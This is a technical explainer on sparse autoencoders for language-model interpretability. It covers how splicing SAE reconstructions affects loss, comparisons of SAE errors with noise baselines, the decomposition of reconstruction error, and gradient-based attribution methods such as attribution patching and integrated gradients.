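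The ranking differs between models. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserved the model's performance better than attention SAEs. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on interactions between tokens, so that errors in them do more harm. Both explanations are conjectures, and the attention SAEs aren't directly comparable, because Gemma Scope's reconstruct the output before its final linear transformation and Qwen3's reconstruct it afterwards. In Qwen3, residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserved performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and gradually better after that.

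The type of text also affects the result. Lieberum and colleagues measured the smallest loss increases on a collection of mathematics problems, which they attribute to the problems' formulaic wording. They measured the largest increases on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, and attribute these to training the SAEs on mostly English text.

### Splicing several layers at once

Researchers would like to replace the activations at many layers with reconstructions in the same run, so that they can follow a computation from layer to layer in terms of latents. But the errors build up, because the first reconstruction changes the input to later layers. The second SAE then receives an activation unlike those it was trained on and adds its own error.

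*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) measured the loss of Llama-3.1-8B with several SAEs inserted at once. The SAEs were public ones with 131,072 latents, 50 of them active per token. With three SAEs, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the loss was 3.55 nats. With five, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, it was almost 10 nats, which is worse than ignoring the context and predicting every token from its overall frequency. With seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, it was 7.83 nats. Since the loss was lower with seven SAEs than with five, the choice of layers must matter as well as the number.

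Several SAEs can therefore be useless when used together, even if each is acceptable when used alone. Researchers who trace connections between latents usually avoid this problem by adding the error terms back at each layer. This restores the model's predictions, but part of the computation passes through vectors that nobody has interpreted.

Chen and colleagues instead kept the SAEs fixed and adapted the language model to them. They trained small additions to the model's weights to bring its predictions with the SAEs in place closer to the original model's. With three SAEs, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is lower than the unadapted model's loss with a single SAE. With seven, it fell from 7.83 to 2.78.

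They also tested single SAEs from Gemma Scope, adapting only the layers after the SAE, and this removed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss increase. The reconstruction was no more accurate than before, so a good part of the loss increase in these cases seems to occur because later layers can't use a vector unlike those they were trained on, even though it still contains much of the relevant information. However, the adapted model has different weights, so an explanation of how it computes an answer may not hold for the original.

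### A certificate for the spliced model

A loss increase measured on a sample of text may not hold for other text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, by Dibyanayan Bandyopadhyay and Asif Ekbal, derives a bound that applies, with 95 per cent confidence, to all text of the same kind. They first run the SAE on a calibration set and collect a pool of every latent that becomes active. On separate test text they then measure three quantities:

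- the loss of the spliced model when the SAE may use only latents from the pool
- the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model spliced with the full SAE
- the mismatch rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the full SAE uses a latent from outside the pool.

These combine into an upper bound on the original model's loss:

original loss ≤ spliced loss + average difference + Δ · mismatch rate + sampling margin

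The argument has two steps. First, the original model's loss can exceed the fully spliced model's loss by at most the average difference between the two models. Second, restricting the SAE to the pool changes the loss only when the SAE needs a latent outside the pool, and then by at most Δ, the largest possible difference. Ordinary losses have no upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average every prediction with a uniform guess, which keeps each probability above a fixed minimum. The sampling margin shrinks as the test set grows.

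For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the loss of the spliced model is 6.206 bits (one nat is 1.44 bits), the average difference is 0.915 and the mismatch term is 0.049. With unlimited test data, these add up to a bound of 7.17 bits on the original model's loss. That loss can be measured directly and is 5.29 bits, so the certificate is mainly useful as a test of the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count it as informative if the bound is below the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 16.97 bits for Llama.

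The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the bound with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Loss of spliced model (bits) | KL (bits) | Same top prediction as original | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
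| 24 | 7.90 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

The SAEs at layers 4 to 16 can't pass with any amount of data, but those from layer 20 onwards can, and later layers need less. The measures can also disagree in practice, since layer 28 has a slightly lower loss than layer 24 but a slightly higher KL.

An SAE on an early layer might do badly because its reconstructions are poor or because the errors can grow over the many layers that remain. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original activation and the reconstruction separately through the next few layers and compared the results after each one. In Llama, errors from layers 4 and 8 were considerable at the start and grew sharply within one or two layers, while errors from layers 24 to 30 started small and grew little, so both causes contribute. In GPT-2 Small,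 the bounds were nearly the same at every layer tested, so early layers aren't harder to certify in general.

The Llama figures probably make the SAEs look worse than they are. These SAEs were designed to use 192 active latents per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed them only 64, to match the other models. At layer 30, increasing the number of active latents from 16 to 128 reduced the number of test sequences the SAE needed to pass from about 774,000 to about 1,000. The sequences were also only 32 tokens long.

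However, the pass mark is low. The spliced model's loss is roughly the original loss plus the average difference, so the bound counts that difference twice. If the mismatch rate were zero, an SAE for Llama could pass with enough data as long as splicing added less than about 5.8 bits per token to the loss, half the distance from 5.29 to 16.97. An increase of 5.8 bits would multiply the perplexity by more than 50. The SAE at layer 20 passes although the spliced model agrees with the original's top prediction on only 36 per cent of tokens. Splicing at that layer also lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, from 63 to 44 per cent. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the spliced model behaves like the original, although failing it is strong evidence that the SAE, as used, loses much of what the model needs.

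The certificate is not evidence about individual latents, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that it doesn't cover their meaning or causal role. The two loss terms depend only on the reconstructed vectors, and the mismatch term depends only on whether each active latent was also active somewhere in the calibration text. For the Llama SAE at layer 30, increasing that text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens reduced the mismatch rate from 25 per cent to 0.3 per cent and barely changed the loss terms. At the larger size, the pool held 99.7 per cent of all latents.

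In another experiment, they kept every coefficient but assigned it to a different, randomly chosen latent. The average difference in loss rose substantially in all three models they tested, so the reconstruction depends on matching each coefficient with the right direction. But they point out that this would also be true of a dictionary whose directions meant nothing to a human reader.

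## Are the reconstruction errors harmless noise?

Splicing an SAE's reconstruction into a model changes the model's predictions, but so would any other error of the same size. Researchers therefore compare SAE errors with random errors of equal length to find out whether the SAE errors do more harm than their size suggests.

### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, made this comparison in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The SAEs had 32 latents for every dimension, and the text consisted of 16,000 passages of 128 tokens. For each activation x, Gurnee measured the distance to its reconstruction, ε = ‖x − x̂‖, and constructed a random vector at the same distance:

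x_random = x + ε·u

Here u is a random vector of length 1, with every direction equally likely, so the noise is isotropic. Gurnee then ran the later layers on x̂ and on x_random and compared both sets of predictions with the original model's.

In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the SAE reconstructions as for the random vectors, depending on the layer, and the increase in loss was about 2 to 4 times as high. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, because an attention SAE replaces the output of only one layer.

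In the residual stream, the harm came from the direction of the reconstructions, so shrinkage doesn't explain the gap. The reconstructions were shorter than the activations, but when Gurnee kept each activation's direction and gave it the length of its reconstruction, the KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the length of the activations raised the KL slightly, because it moved them further from x. For the attention SAEs, length accounted for a larger share of the harm.

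Errors at different tokens could also have added up, because an SAE might make similar errors on many tokens in a passage. The random vectors were independent of each other, so their effects on a later token would tend to cancel. Gurnee therefore replaced only the activation at token 32 and measured the KL at that token and the ones after it. All the effects were smaller, but the SAE's KL was still more than twice the random vector's at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 for layer 11, where little of the model remains to carry a change from one token to the next.

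Individual tokens vary a lot around these averages. For single tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors and compared their KLs with the reconstruction's. Some reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random vector, while others had a far higher KL than nearly all of them. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but rare tokens did not have larger gaps than common ones.

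### What the gap could mean

Gurnee calls the errors pathological in the post's title, but offers several explanations without choosing between them. One is that the SAE omits features the model uses. An SAE is trained to keep few latents active, which makes it hard to represent features that are active on most tokens. GPT-2's representation of position, for example, occupies about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active latents to reproduce a token's position exactly. If it drops some features to keep fewer latents active, later layers lose them completely, whereas random noise would only blur them.

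Isotropic noise may also be too mild a comparison. Gurnee gives the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations occupy only 500 dimensions and the rest have little effect on the model's output. Half of the noise's squared length is then in dimensions that barely matter. For small errors, KL grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error of the same size confined to the 500 dimensions that matter would have about twice the KL of isotropic noise. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 could arise simply because GPT-2 uses about 170 of its 768 dimensions (22 per cent) and the SAE's errors lie within them.

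A third explanation would count in the SAE's favour. A commenter on Gurnee's post argued that later layers depend on an activation's inner products with feature directions, and that a network in superposition must be insensitive to small changes in these values, because overlapping features constantly cause them. For example, an error of length 10 in a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has an inner product of about 10/√768, or 0.36, with any one feature direction. A layer insensitive to changes below 1 would be unaffected. But if the whole error lies along one feature direction, the value for that feature changes by 10. On this account, an SAE that has found the right directions but gets some coefficients slightly wrong should do more harm than isotropic noise of the same size.

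An SAE that leaves out a feature also makes an error along that feature's direction, so we can't tell from a high KL which kind of SAE we have. The commenter suggested slightly changing the coefficients of the active latents while keeping the same latents active. If the SAE's directions are right, this should do more harm than isotropic noise of the same size. However, any directions within the part of the space the model uses would probably pass this test. Gurnee replied that, under the theory, SAE errors should also nearly always be much worse than random ones, but for many tokens in the experiment they weren't.

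Some evidence suggests that models ignore small changes to their activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations at an early layer of GPT-2 small towards random vectors, and the KL barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector instead of a real activation, the KL rose immediately. They caution that these results may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors unlike those it normally computes. In the same experiments, isotropic noise had much less effect than noise with the covariance of real activations, which supports that explanation.

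### A baseline shaped like real activations

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's comparison with noise that varies mostly in the directions in which activations vary. They construct it as follows:

1. Estimate the mean and the covariance matrix of real activations. The covariance matrix describes how widely the activations vary in each direction.
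2. Draw two vectors from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance.
3. Subtract one from the other, which cancels the mean.
4. Scale the difference to length ε and add it to x.

If the activations' standard deviation is ten times as large along one axis as along another, the same is true of the random vectors. About 99 per cent of their variance in those two dimensions then lies along the first axis, whereas isotropic noise would have equal variance along both.

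It might seem simpler to draw a single random vector r and move x towards it, as Heimersheim and Mendel had done. But moving halfway gives

x + ½(r − x) = ½x + ½r

which removes half of the original activation as well as adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −x changed the predictions more than directions without it, so the earlier method had partly measured the effect of deleting x. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its finding that the model is especially sensitive to directions pointing towards other real activations.

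As a second baseline, Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a sum of features too, though some have negative coefficients that the model might never produce. At layer 6, the two baselines had almost the same effect on the predictions.

Lee and Heimersheim found the same gap as Gurnee when they used isotropic noise. With either of the new baselines, the KL was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly the same for SAEs with several different L0s. The match was less consistent at other layers, and a forum version of the paper leaves open whether this is due to the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves.

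They also lengthened the error vectors at layer 6 far beyond their real size, to a length of 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two activations there. For ordinary SAEs, the KL followed nearly the same curve as for the covariance-based noise, but it followed a different curve for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's outputs.

### What the new baseline settles

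Given this result, the ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 is no longer good evidence that SAEs make unusually damaging errors. Most of the gap appears to come from comparing the errors with noise that has little effect on GPT-2. However, the evidence is strongest for one layer of one small model, and the remaining differences between layers are still unexplained.

The errors still do harm. Changing the baseline doesn't change the spliced model's KL, which is as high as it was in Gurnee's experiment. An SAE that reproduced the most important parts of the activation, and made its errors where they don't affect later layers, would do less harm than noise shaped like real activations. At layer 6, these SAEs did about as much harm as that noise.

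The match also doesn't show that the errors are noise. The difference between two real activations may be made of features, so an error made of missing features could have much the same effect. Lee and Heimersheim's result removes a reason to think that SAEs omit important features, but SAEs could still be omitting them.

The errors and the noise can also produce equal KL while pointing in different directions. Delisle and Tan found that less than 0.3 per cent of the squared error of their SAEs lay along the dominant direction, which carries nearly all the variance in GPT-2. Noise with the covariance of all tokens would lie mostly along that direction. This probably doesn't explain why the KL matched, because the difference between two real activations seldom involves a token with massive activations, yet it had nearly the same effect as the covariance-based noise. But the difference in direction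 does show that neither baseline is a model of what the SAE gets wrong.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved one activation step by step towards a second and recorded where the model's response changed most steeply. They then repeated this, moving towards the SAE's reconstruction of the second activation instead. The results were almost identical, with a small, systematic shift that suggests the model responds slightly less to reconstructions. In this respect, a reconstruction behaves much like a real activation with some information missing.

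### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector directly. "Dark matter" is a nickname for what SAEs fail to explain. Researchers use the term for several quantities, including unexplained variance and the error vector. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that the published figures are not interchangeable.

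Ordinary noise would be unrelated to the activation. An SAE's error can't be unrelated to it, because the SAE computes x̂ from x, but the relationship could be too irregular for a simple rule to capture. Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear prediction of the error:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + a

where B is a matrix and a is a vector. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily.

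The prediction explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in typical cases. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, explaining 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length. Both ranges would be far lower if the errors were unstructured noise.

Missing features would produce errors that a linear map can predict. Suppose the two coordinates of x represent separate features and the SAE has a latent only for the first. If x = (3, 2), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 2). On every input, the error is the second coordinate of x, so a linear map predicts it perfectly. Shrinkage would also produce a linear error, since x̂ = 0.9x leaves an error of 0.1x. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. But if shrinkage were the main cause, the predicted error would point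 in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine near 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

They propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can describe. The error then has three components:

error = missing features + dense part + introduced error

Introduced error comes from the SAE itself, for example when it activates the wrong latent or gives the right one the wrong coefficient or direction. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error is mostly missing features and the dense part, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

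### What remains as SAEs grow

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction leaves only the nonlinear error. For example, if an SAE leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of that error, the nonlinear error is 15 per cent of the variance.

In middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs became wider at the same L0. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in linear error, as one would expect if wider SAEs learn features that narrower ones miss. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the curves and found that some linear error would remain even at very large widths. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a power law fits SAE error best when it includes a constant that doesn't shrink with width.

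The floor is lower for SAEs that allow more latents to be active. In some layers, the nonlinear error also appeared to decrease with width, although too few SAEs were available to be sure. The extrapolation assumes that trends seen in existing SAEs continue in much larger ones.

Wider SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, and the result predicted a larger SAE's errors well. Researchers could therefore estimate where a larger SAE will do badly before they train it.

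### Does the SAE introduce the nonlinear part?

Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on activations with known components. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and passed them through the SAE again, with some latents removed to imitate missing features. They added noise to the input to imitate the dense part and noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and their estimate of introduced error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. The correlations with the other kind of noise were only 0.10 and 0.14.

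The method didn't work on sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even with no added noise, the estimated nonlinear error changed as Engels and colleagues removed features, when it should have stayed at zero. A linear map can isolate a missing feature only if the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to those of the other active features. In superposition, features overlap, so some of the error from missing features may look nonlinear. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the nonlinear part as an upper bound on introduced error.

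They also took a Gemma SAE whose error was split about equally between the linear and nonlinear parts, and trained a new SAE on each part. If the nonlinear part contained fewer unlearned features, an SAE should reconstruct it less accurately than the linear part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are in the predicted direction but small. The SAE still explained about 41 per cent of the nonlinear part's variance, so that part evidently has some structure of its own.

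Another experiment, by Engels and colleagues, bears on whether SAEs have the right directions but the wrong coefficients. They kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that picks latents and coefficients for each activation separately. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If a poor encoder caused most of the error, the search should have helped much more. However, gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best combination, and these SAEs were newer than those in Gurnee's experiment.

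### Both parts affect the model's predictions

Engels and colleagues then measured how much each part of the error matters to the model. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced x with one of two vectors:

x̂ + linear error

x̂ + nonlinear error

They calculated how much each addition reduced the loss increase caused by splicing. Both reduced it roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part may have contributed slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore can't be dismissed as harmless, even if the SAE introduced most of it.

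This also limits what wider SAEs can achieve. If the nonlinear error at a given L0 stays constant as SAEs get wider, the share of the loss increase that it causes should stay roughly constant too. Some of the nonlinear error can be predicted from SAEs on earlier components. Reconstructions of the preceding attention output, MLP output and residual stream each explained between 4 and 14 per cent of it, and at most about 10 per cent of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction, x̂, explained 50 per cent of the nonlinear error, but this is partly because the nonlinear error is defined in terms of x̂.

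### Later evidence

In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues used the same split to compare their medical SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope. On medical text, Gemma Scope left more linearly predictable error, and a larger share of the medical SAEs' error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear part contains features an SAE could learn, since an SAE trained on a narrower subject can use its latents for details that a general SAE leaves out. But the comparison doesn't show where the nonlinear part comes from.

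*What is the functional role of SAE errors* tested whether the errors matter when Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error terms from the circuit, the set of components used to explain this behaviour, destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it completely. The study suggests that the errors may carry intermediate results that the model represents across several layers, so that an SAE at any one layer captures them badly. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that spreading a feature across layers doesn't by itself force an SAE to make errors at one of them. It would help to know whether the linear or nonlinear part of the error term was needed. If it was the linear part, the SAE probably left out something the model uses for agreement, but if it was the nonlinear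 part, restoring the error term may only have cancelled mistakes that the SAE introduced.

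## How can gradients estimate what each latent does to the output?

Splicing tests all of an SAE's latents together. To find out what one latent does, a researcher can ablate it by setting it to zero and run the rest of the model again, but this takes a separate run for every latent. Researchers can skip inactive latents, which are already zero. With 50 active latents per token, a passage of 100 tokens still has 5,000 combinations of latent and position to test at each layer, or 130,000 in a model with 26 layers.

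Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients, using about as much compute as three or four ordinary runs. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* for attention heads, neurons and other parts of a model, and it works the same way for latents. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, he estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster than running separate patches.

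### From ablation to a gradient

Let m be the target, a number calculated from the model's output, such as the log-probability of "Paris". Let a be the value of one latent at one position. If the rest of that layer's activation stays fixed, m depends only on a, and the gradient m′(a) is the rate at which m rises as a increases. A Taylor expansion gives the target after the latent changes by δ:

m(a + δ) = m(a) + m′(a)·δ + ½·m″(a)·δ² + …

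Attribution patching drops everything after the gradient term, which amounts to treating m as a straight line:

m(a + δ) − m(a) ≈ m′(a)·δ

Setting the latent to zero means δ = −a, so

estimated change from zeroing = −a · m′(a)

For example, a latent with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 gets an estimate of −1. These formulas subtract the ordinary run from the changed run, so they have the opposite sign from the ablation effect defined earlier. A negative estimate means removing the latent lowers the target.

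To estimate the effect of patching in a value a′ from another input, a researcher uses δ = a′ − a instead. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", where the target is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Latents with the same value on both inputs get an estimate of zero, so the comparison picks out latents related to grammatical number. Zeroing also picks out latents for anything else the prediction depends on, such as the text being in English. Marks and colleagues use zero when an input has no natural counterpart.

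### The recipe

For an SAE at one layer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model up to that layer and compute the latents' values, the reconstruction x̂ and the error term, x − x̂.
2. Replace x with x̂ plus the error term, and treat the error term as a constant. The sum equals x, so the model's output doesn't change.
3. Run the remaining layers and calculate m.
4. Run backpropagation from m. This algorithm, which developers also use to train networks, finds the gradient of one number with respect to every earlier value in a single backward pass.
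5. Multiply each latent's value by its gradient and reverse the sign.

If the software also differentiated the error term, every latent's gradient would be zero. The sum x̂ + (x − x̂) equals x whatever the latents' values are, so the error term would cancel any change in the reconstruction. Holding the error constant lets a change in a latent change the activation. It also makes the estimate correspond to an ablation that subtracts the latent's contribution from the original activation, not from the reconstruction.

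By the chain rule, a latent's gradient is the inner product of its decoder direction, dᵢ, with g, the gradient of m with respect to x:

∂m/∂zᵢ = g · dᵢ

A researcher could therefore run the unmodified model, compute g once, and obtain every latent's gradient from it. Take the two-dimensional example from the beginning, where x = (2.7, 0.9). Latent 1 has a value of 2 and the direction (1, 0), latent 2 has a value of 1 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the error term is (0.1, 0.1). If g = (0.5, −1), the estimates are

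latent 1: −2 · 0.5 = −1

latent 2: −1 · (0.3 − 0.8) = +0.5

error term: −(0.05 − 0.1) = +0.05

They add up to −0.45, which is also the estimate for setting the whole activation to zero. Nanda points out that such sums are valid within a layer but not across layers. Suppose a latent at layer 5 affects the output only by activating a latent at layer 8. If removing either one lowers the target by 1, removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2.

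When researchers insert SAEs at several layers, the constant error terms mean that gradients can reach earlier layers only through the SAEs' encoders. Marks and colleagues correct this by copying the gradient at each SAE's output straight back to its input. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses a compact version of the method for a single SAE with 12,288 latents in GPT-2 Small. The later layers receive x + x̂ − c, where c is a copy of x̂ that the software treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel in value, but x̂ still has a gradient.

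### Where one gradient fails

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but setting a latent to zero may be a large change. Suppose the target is m(a) = min(a, 1), which rises with the latent's activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays constant. At a = 3 the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0, but zeroing the latent lowers m from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. This problem, called saturation, can occur in a language model when, for example, the target is a probability already close to 1.

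Curvature can also make the estimate too large. If m(a) = a² and a = 2, the gradient is 4 and the estimate is −2 · 4 = −8. Setting a to 0 changes m by only −4, because the curve flattens towards zero. The estimate omits the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ · 2 · (−2)² = 4, which accounts for the entire error.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate this term for real models with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. The correction wouldn't help in the saturation example, because the second derivative at a = 3 is also zero. Another version of their method splits the change into several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one, so it can detect a slope that appears further along.

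Saturation is the more serious problem for a researcher who plans to check the highest-scoring latents by ablating them, because ablation would correct the estimate of −8, but the researcher would not ablate a latent with an estimate of 0. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) recommends attribution patching as a filter before real patching, and modifies it to reduce false negatives of this kind.

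### Integrated gradients

Averaging the gradient over the whole distance from zero to a removes both errors. The total change in a function is the integral of its slope, so

m(0) − m(a) = −∫₀ᵃ m′(t) dt = −a · (average of m′ between 0 and a)

The formula stays the same but uses an average gradient instead of the gradient at a. This gives the exact answer in the saturation example. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 3, so the average is ⅓ and the result is −3 · ⅓ = −1. The result is also exact for m(a) = a² with a = 2, where the average slope is 2 and the result is −4.

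In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a few points. With five samples at the midpoints of equal intervals, the saturation example gives

values: 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7

gradients: 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

estimate: −3 · 0.4 = −1.2

Fifty samples would give −1.02. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to measure how much each part of a network's input, such as a pixel, contributes to its output. Their path starts at a baseline that carries no information, such as a black image. For latents, the baseline is zero or the values from a second input.

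Each sample needs its own forward and backward pass, and Marks and colleagues use ten samples. The latents of one layer can share these passes, but latents at different layers can't, because changing the earlier ones would also change the later ones. The compute needed therefore grows with the number of samples and the depth of the model. Zhang and Wang estimate it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

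*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu et al., 2024) avoids most of this computation by averaging only the gradients at the two ends of the path. For a², this gives (4 + 0)/2 · (−2) = −4, which is exact because the gradient changes at a constant rate. In the saturation example, it gives (0 + 1)/2 · (−3) = −1.5.

### Redundant latents

Ablation itself can mislead when two latents have the same effect. Suppose m = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) and both latents have a value of 1. Ablating either one alone leaves m at 1, so each gets a score of 0, even though ablating both lowers m to 0. The gradient with respect to each latent is also 0 at these values.

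Integrated gradients can give two different answers here. If a researcher lowers latent 1 from 1 to 0 while latent 2 stays at 1, the slope is 0 all the way and latent 1 scores 0. But when the latents of a layer share runs, the researcher lowers them all together. If z stands for the current values of all the latents and α goes from 0 to 1, the path consists of the points αz, and

m(z) − m(0) = Σ zᵢ · (average of ∂m/∂zᵢ along the path)

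In the example, the sum a₁ + a₂ equals 2α, so both slopes are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Each latent's score is −½, and the scores add up to −1, the true effect of removing both latents. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

However, a score of −½ doesn't show that the latents are redundant. Suppose instead that the target requires both latents, with m = max(a₁ + a₂ − 1, 0). Removing either one now lowers m from 1 to 0. Each latent still scores −½, because the slopes are 0 for the first half of the shared path and 1 for the second half.

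| | Either latent is enough: min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | Both are needed: max(a₁ + a₂ − 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one latent | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient estimate for one latent | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, one latent at a time | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, both together | −½ | −½ |
| Ablating both latents | −1 | −1 |

Ablation measures whether the output depends on a latent when all the others are present, while shared integrated gradients divide the total effect among the latents. The division depends on the path. If a researcher removed latent 1 completely before starting on latent 2, the redundant pair would score 0 and −1, which also add up to −1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for the straight path, saying that only it satisfies a list of desirable properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that each of these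 arguments fixes the type of path in advance. The path also starts from an activation that the model would probably never produce, one containing only the SAE's offset and the error term.

Restoring latents can reveal redundancy that removing them hides. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. If either latent is enough, restoring one when both are at zero raises the target from 0 to 1. The gradient at zero is 1, so attribution patching from there also finds both latents. If both latents are needed, restoring one does nothing and removing one has the full effect. Testing both restoration and removal therefore distinguishes the two cases in the table.

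Redundancy can also span layers. GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads that contribute little until a researcher ablates an earlier head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation replaced about 70 per cent of the original component's contribution. Suppose a latent with value a contributes a to the target, and a later component adds 1 − a whenever a is below 1. At a = 2, zeroing the latent changes the target by −1, from 2 to 1, but the gradient estimates a change of −2 because the later component is inactive at that value. Nanda sees some advantage in this error, since the gradient can identify an important component even if the model would largely compensate for its removal.

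### Why KL divergence gives zero for every latent

KL divergence is a good measure of how much an ablation changes the predictions, but Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that it can't be used with a gradient taken at the unaltered output. KL is never negative and is zero at the unaltered output, so that output is a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. Every estimate is therefore zero, however important the latent is.

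Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a latent with a value of 2 makes the first more likely, giving probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Zeroing the latent would make both probabilities 0.5. This change produces a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, but the gradient estimate is 0. The estimate is also 0 for any other smooth measure of distance from the original output, such as the squared difference between the old and new probabilities.

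Without the error term, the KL would start above zero, but its gradient would show which changes to the latents would bring the spliced model closer to the original, not how much each latent contributes. Integrated gradients can use KL, because the gradient is zero only at the unaltered end of the path. Researchers can also rank with one measure and test with another. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, rank connections between latents at different layers by integrated gradients, with the later latents' values as targets. They then cut connections and measure the KL of the resulting predictions. Elimadi similarly uses a task-specific target for the gradients and measures KL only after zeroing latents.

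### Choosing the target

The target determines which latents count as important. The model's final layer gives every token a score called a logit, and a token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

Suppose that after "The teacher", a model gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "are" 0.1 and "near" 0.3. Two latents are active, each with a value of 1. The verb latent raises the logits of "is" and "are" by 2 each. The singular latent raises the logit of "is" by 0.5 and lowers that of "are" by 0.5. The gradient estimates for zeroing them are as follows:

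| Target | Verb latent | Singular latent |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "is" minus logit of "are" | 0 | −1 |
| Log-probability of "is" | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| Probability of "is" | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Loss, if the next token is "is" | +0.60 | +0.25 |
| Loss, if the next token is "near" | −1.40 | −0.25 |

The logit difference leaves out the verb latent because that latent raises the logits of both verbs equally. This metric is useful for studying how the model chooses between singular and plural, but a researcher who used it to study why the model predicts a verb at all would miss the most important latent. The verb latent ranks first when the metric is the log-probability of "is", which depends on both whether the model predicts a verb and which form it chooses.

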